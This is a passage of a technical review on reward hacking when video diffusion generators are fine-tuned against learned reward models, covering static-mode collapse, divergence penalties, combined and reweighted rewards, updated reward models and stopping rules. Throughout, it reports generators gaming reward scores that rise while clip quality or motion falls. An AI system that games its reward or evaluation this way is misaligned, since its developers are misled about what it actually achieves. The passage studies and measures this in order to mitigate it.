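The fall in dynamic degree means that only 20 of the 72 test clips had movement, down from 49. Subject consistency rose as movement decreased, so a developer who monitored only that score would have thought the generator was improving.

Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator drifting away from the reward model's training data. The reward model learned from labelled pairs of videos, and its scores are reliable only for similar clips. As training changes the generator, it produces clips unlike the labelled ones, and the reward model has no labels to correct its errors on them. If the reward model happens to score these clips highly, training makes the generator produce more of them.

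Their measurements support this account. They measured the distance from each clip to its ten nearest neighbours, using the features from which the reward model computes its scores. For generated clips, this distance was 1.16 times that for real clips before training and 0.74 times after 1,000 steps, so the generated clips had bunched together. In a larger sample from a frozen-reward run, only 1.3% of nearest-neighbour links paired a real clip with a generated one. The generated clips lay beyond the highest-scoring real ones, and almost all of them had high rewards.

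Drift is only part of the explanation. Before any training, the reward model scored generated clips higher than real ones, with averages of 0.666 and 0.551. It also shares part of its network with the generator, so training the generator changes the features that determine the reward, even though the scoring layers are frozen. This probably makes it easier to exploit than a separate model such as VideoReward, which scores finished frames.

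The same study gives direct evidence that a reward model's pair accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether it is safe to train a generator on. Su and colleagues built four reward models from different layers of the generator and, for each one, counted the training updates before dynamic degree fell below 30%.

| Layer used | Updates before the fall | Correlation with imaging quality | Pair accuracy |
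|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4% |
| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2% |
| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6% |

The most accurate reward model lasted longest, but the one from layer 16 failed sooner than the less accurate one from layer 4. The correlation between reward and VBench's imaging quality on generated clips correctly predicted the order of all four models, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

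### Penalising distance from the original

A divergence penalty limits how far the generator can drift, but it does not distinguish between deserved and undeserved rewards. In the earlier example, a clip that gets 2 extra points for real quality is boosted as much as one that gets them for gloss. Raising the penalty weight β therefore reduces both the undeserved gloss and the real improvement.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, tested the penalty on image generators. It slowed the rise in reward, but once runs with and without it had reached similar rewards, they saw similar hacking in both, such as repeated styles and missing backgrounds. They compared the images by eye themselves, without a panel of raters. The result suggests that the penalty mostly delays hacking.

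Results on video are similar. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) used VideoReward's scores to train HunyuanVideo 1.5. Adding the penalty usually improved visual metrics but lowered the rewards, and the paper attributes this pattern to reward hacking. These results come from VideoReward and other automatic metrics.

Developers can also keep the generator close to real videos by continuing its ordinary training alongside the reward training. Su and colleagues' run in the table included this safeguard. Without it, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates, clips blurred by step 15, grid patterns appeared by step 24, and the output had collapsed by step 100.

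However, training on real videos can also reduce movement. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image-to-video generator SVD on real clips without a reward, and the share of generated clips with movement fell from 67% to 33%. A generator that becomes more static during reward training is therefore not always exploiting the reward. FVD improved from 396 to 323, but this is misleading because FVD responds mostly to the appearance of frames.

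### Combining several rewards

Developers of large generators have seen the same loss of movement. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes training with HPSv3, a reward model for still images, which reduced motion in the clips when used alone. The developers added a motion reward to counteract this and a third reward for fit to the prompt. They cite the rise in all three rewards as evidence of balanced improvement, but these are the scores that training was meant to raise.

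Later developers have added more reward terms. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses six reward models to prevent several failures, including "static mode collapse", the tendency to make still, image-like clips. One of the six is a vision-language model that grades movement from 1 to 5, and the developers convert the grade to a reward between 0 and 1. They report that this reward overcomes the collapse without harming consistency.

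A plain reward for movement would encourage shaking, so some teams limit the reward. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) defines a motion reward that is 0 below a minimum amount of movement, rises to 1 at a target and falls back to 0 at a maximum. For example, with a minimum of 2 pixels, a target of 6 and a maximum of 14, movement of 4 or 10 pixels earns 0.5. The paper's usual mixture weights VideoReward's prompt score at 1.5, VideoReward's motion score at 1, a motion reward based on optical flow at 0.7, and two versions of HPSv3 at 0.1 each. It leaves out VideoReward's visual quality score.

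Clips can lose movement even when the generator's weights don't change. *NoisEasier* (2026) adjusts only the starting noise to raise a clip's rewards, and finds that rewards from vision-language models often favour static content. It adds a motion reward that discounts camera movement, so a slow drift across an empty room receives little reward.

Several rewards are harder to exploit than one if they have different faults. A frozen clip may score well on beauty but badly on motion, while a shaking clip may do the reverse. But if both rewards favour glossy clips, combining them won't correct that bias. In Liang and colleagues' image experiments, a reward that checked only for the correct objects made backgrounds disappear, and adding a reward trained on human preferences brought them back. The added reward reduced and delayed reward hacking, but the generator could still come to rely on shortcuts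 after long training.

### Changing the weights during training

A fixed weighted sum still lets a generator trade one quality for another, as Flow-DPO did with the shrinking β. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how strong motion rewards can produce flicker and camera shake, and how a reward for matching the prompt can reduce movement.

They also identify a problem with GRPO's formula. Suppose four clips have rewards of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. Later in training, the rewards might be 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91, but the advantages would be the same. The difference of 0.01 may be noise, yet training acts on it as strongly as on the earlier difference of 0.6.

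Their method, TaRoS, recalculates the weight of each reward for every group of clips. A reward gets more weight if the group's average is high compared with a set threshold, and if its scores differ clearly between clips. The method measures that difference with

S = (√G − Σ|r| / √(Σr²)) / (√G − 1),

where G is the number of clips. S is 0 if all the rewards are equal and 1 if only one of them is above zero. Rewards that barely distinguish the clips therefore count for less.

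Li, Liang and colleagues compared TaRoS with DanceGRPO, a standard GRPO method, on the small version of Wan 2.1. With VideoReward's scores as the rewards, DanceGRPO lowered the VBench total from 79.58 to 79.46, while TaRoS raised it to 79.84. With grades from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the rewards, the total rose to 79.72 with DanceGRPO and 80.56 with TaRoS.

Another test measured success by VideoReward's three scores. DanceGRPO raised the scores for motion and fit to the prompt but lowered visual quality from 3.448 to 3.412, while TaRoS raised all three. This comparison is circular in the same way as Flow-DPO's win rates. A separate aesthetic predictor gave DanceGRPO and TaRoS nearly equal scores, 5.246 and 5.252.

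Sixty-five raters each compared 20 pairs of clips, one from the generator trained with TaRoS and one from the original generator. They preferred the TaRoS clip's visual quality in 52% of judgements and the original's in 17%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. For motion, the figures were 48% and 19%. Training evidently helped, but the raters didn't compare TaRoS with DanceGRPO, so the study can't show whether people would notice the benefit of changing the weights. The researchers say that TaRoS reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

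They also checked whether rewards depend on a clip's subject, which a generator could exploit by producing more of the subjects that score well. On 2,000 real videos grouped by topic, VideoReward's scores varied far more than Qwen's, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of up to 55.84 compared with 3.4. This is a reason to distrust VideoReward across topics, but low variation alone doesn't make Qwen accurate, since a model that gave every clip the same score would have a variation of 0.

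### Updating the reward model as the generator changes

If the generator's clips drift away from the reward model's training data, developers can add new clips to that data. The Seedance developers alternated between training the generator and training the reward model. Su and colleagues' method, CORE, does this continually, updating the reward model ten times for each generator update. Those ten updates use newly generated clips, preferred real videos and real videos labelled as poor. The poor videos matter because a reward model that compared only real and generated clips could learn to detect harmless traces of generation and ignore quality.

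Updating alone did not prevent collapse. In one run, dynamic degree rose to 89.7, then fell to 19.4 by step 750. The generator was trained toward a fixed score of 0.9, which it never reached, so the reward kept changing the generator.

CORE therefore stops pushing a generated clip's score up once it is as high as that of a real video with the same prompt, which happened in 44% of updates. It also uses a term that keeps the generated clip's features close to those of the real video. Su and colleagues report that dynamic degree was 86.7 at step 600, compared with 68.1 for the original generator, and that the VBench total rose from 83.96 to 84.92.

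Other figures in the study are less favourable. Its list of all runs includes two results for the finished method at step 600, with dynamic degrees of 81.9 and 84.7. Their averages over the six VBench qualities listed are 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original's 81.4, because imaging quality and subject consistency fell as movement increased.

The step count also includes stages that trained only the reward model, so the generator had at most about 300 updates. The run that collapsed at step 750 still had a dynamic degree of 77.8 after 200 generator updates and had collapsed by about 550 updates. CORE may be stable for longer, but the experiment stopped too early to show it. All the results come from VBench and VBench-2.0, with no human ratings.

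Ye and colleagues' method, SHIFT, also updates its reward model, which is trained to distinguish motion in real videos from motion in generated ones. The table shows the results as they added safeguards. The first two columns are averages of VBench scores, and a lower FVD is better.

| Version | Appearance | Motion | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 83.68 | 85.89 | 396 |
| Short-term motion reward only | 81.62 | 91.01 | 503 |
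| Real and generated clips trained at the same noise level | 82.53 | 87.18 | 472 |
| Also updating the reward model | 83.06 | 87.28 | 451 |
| Also adding a long-term motion reward | 83.63 | 86.98 | 402 |

Training on the motion reward alone gave the highest motion score but damaged appearance. Each safeguard repaired some of the damage, and with the complete method the generator ended up close to where it started, with a motion score about 1 point higher. Much of the original gain in motion apparently couldn't be separated from the reward hacking. Ye and colleagues also judged their results by automatic metrics, so it isn't known whether viewers would notice the 1-point gain.

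### Cleaner labels and fewer extreme scores

Developers can also try to remove a reward model's faults before training the generator. *SoliReward* replaces comparisons between clips with a simpler judgment of whether a single clip passes or fails on one quality, such as having bodies without deformities. In a test, five annotators agreed 77% of the time on these pass-or-fail judgments and 55% of the time when comparing pairs.

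The researchers then pair any passing clip with any failing one, even if the prompts differ. They also pair passing clips with each other and treat these pairs as ties, with the penalty

−½ log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − ½ log sigmoid(r_B − r_A).

The penalty for a pair of passing clips is 0.69 if their rewards are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2. Without such pairs, nothing in training penalizes the reward model for scoring one passing clip far above another because of an irrelevant feature.

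Extreme scores have a strong effect in GRPO. If four good clips have rewards of 4, 4, 4 and 8, the clip that scored 8 has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training pushes the generator towards one good clip and away from the other three. Moving all the scores closer together by the same factor wouldn't change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The ties therefore help only if they pull outliers closer to the other scores rather than shrinking all the gaps equally.

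The researchers trained HunyuanVideo with three versions of the reward model. They judged the results with VBench-2.0's detectors for deformed people and VideoReward's motion score.

| Reward model | Pair accuracy | VBench-2.0 human fidelity | VideoReward motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Trained without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Trained with ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
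| With ties and a pass/fail classification penalty | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

The reward models were almost equally accurate but produced clearly different generators. A developer who compared only accuracy would have had no reason to choose the second over the third. The classification penalty reduced the typical gap between passing and failing clips from 3.72 to 2.97, and the researchers suspect that it also erased smaller differences that training needs.

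VideoReward's motion score is a more independent measure here than in the Flow-DPO experiments, because it wasn't the training reward. Training directly on that score raised it only to 0.161, less than training on the new reward model did. Both measures in this test are automatic, so the experiment shows that the scores agree but not whether viewers prefer the clips.

### Using an untuned judge as the reward

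Training a general vision-language model to predict preferences may weaken its broader understanding of video. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) therefore uses an untuned judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the reward. The method splits each prompt into its objects, actions and relations, and gives the judge yes-or-no questions about fit to the prompt, physics and visual quality. It then trains the generator with gradients passed directly through the judge, so that the judge becomes more likely to give a prepared answer and explanation. For questions about physics and quality, the judge also receives, as a reference, a real video with the same caption.

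Training the small Wan 2.1 on questions about any single group of qualities lowered its VBench-2.0 score from 52.99 to between 51.81 and 52.45. Training on all three groups together gave a score of 55.38, compared with 53.55 when VideoReward supplied the reward. Without matching real videos as references, the method scored about the same as the original generator.

*Diffusion-DRF* also reports VBench-2.0's diversity score, since diversity can't be measured from single clips. The score fell from 58.6 to 52.4 after training on VideoReward and to 29.5 after training on PickScore, the reward model for still images. It rose to 64.4 after training on the untuned judge. A generator trained on PickScore may therefore make attractive clips that look alike.

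The study then compared clips from the trained and original generators. Sixteen annotators judged which clip in each pair fitted the prompt better, using 200 prompts with three pairs each. The study also used VideoReward, which was not used to train this version, to choose the better clip.

| Judge | Trained generator better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.0% | 54.0% | 17.0% |
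| VideoReward | 53.3% | 11.0% | 35.7% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the trained generator in 63% of pairs, and VideoReward scored it higher in 60%. But people saw no difference in over half the pairs, while VideoReward rarely scored a pair as a tie. If the paper had reported only VideoReward's 53.3%, readers might have concluded that most clips had visibly improved. The annotators didn't judge motion or visual quality. They also compared the trained generator only with the original, so the evidence that it beats generators trained with other methods comes from VBench-2.0 alone.

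### Knowing when to stop

Even with the untuned judge, the generator collapsed after about 3,000 steps. Liu and colleagues found that too much Flow-DPO training seriously damaged video quality while some of the targeted attributes kept improving. They limited the damage with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Liang and colleagues combined several rewards and still recommend stopping training early.

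A developer can't use the training reward to decide when to stop training, since it may keep rising as the clips get worse. *KVPO* (2026), which trains generators of long videos, skips an update if none of the new candidates has a higher reward than a reference clip. This prevents some bad updates, but it can't detect a candidate whose reward is higher than its quality justifies.

A generator trained on a score needs frequent checks, either by people or with a measure that played no part in the training. In one of Su and colleagues' runs with an updated reward model, dynamic degree fell from 83.7 at step 350 to 70.8 at step 400 and 16.7 at step 450, while the scores for aesthetics, smoothness and both kinds of consistency rose.

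The measure used to pick the stopping point also shouldn't be the only one used to judge the result. *Diffusion-DRF* tested several checkpoints of every method on VBench-2.0 and reported the best score for each. This treats the methods alike, but it doesn't show how much a developer would lose by stopping at the wrong time. With longer explanations in the judge's prepared answers, the untuned-judge method scored 54.85 after 2,000 steps and 51.89 after 3,000, which was lower than the score of the generator it started from.
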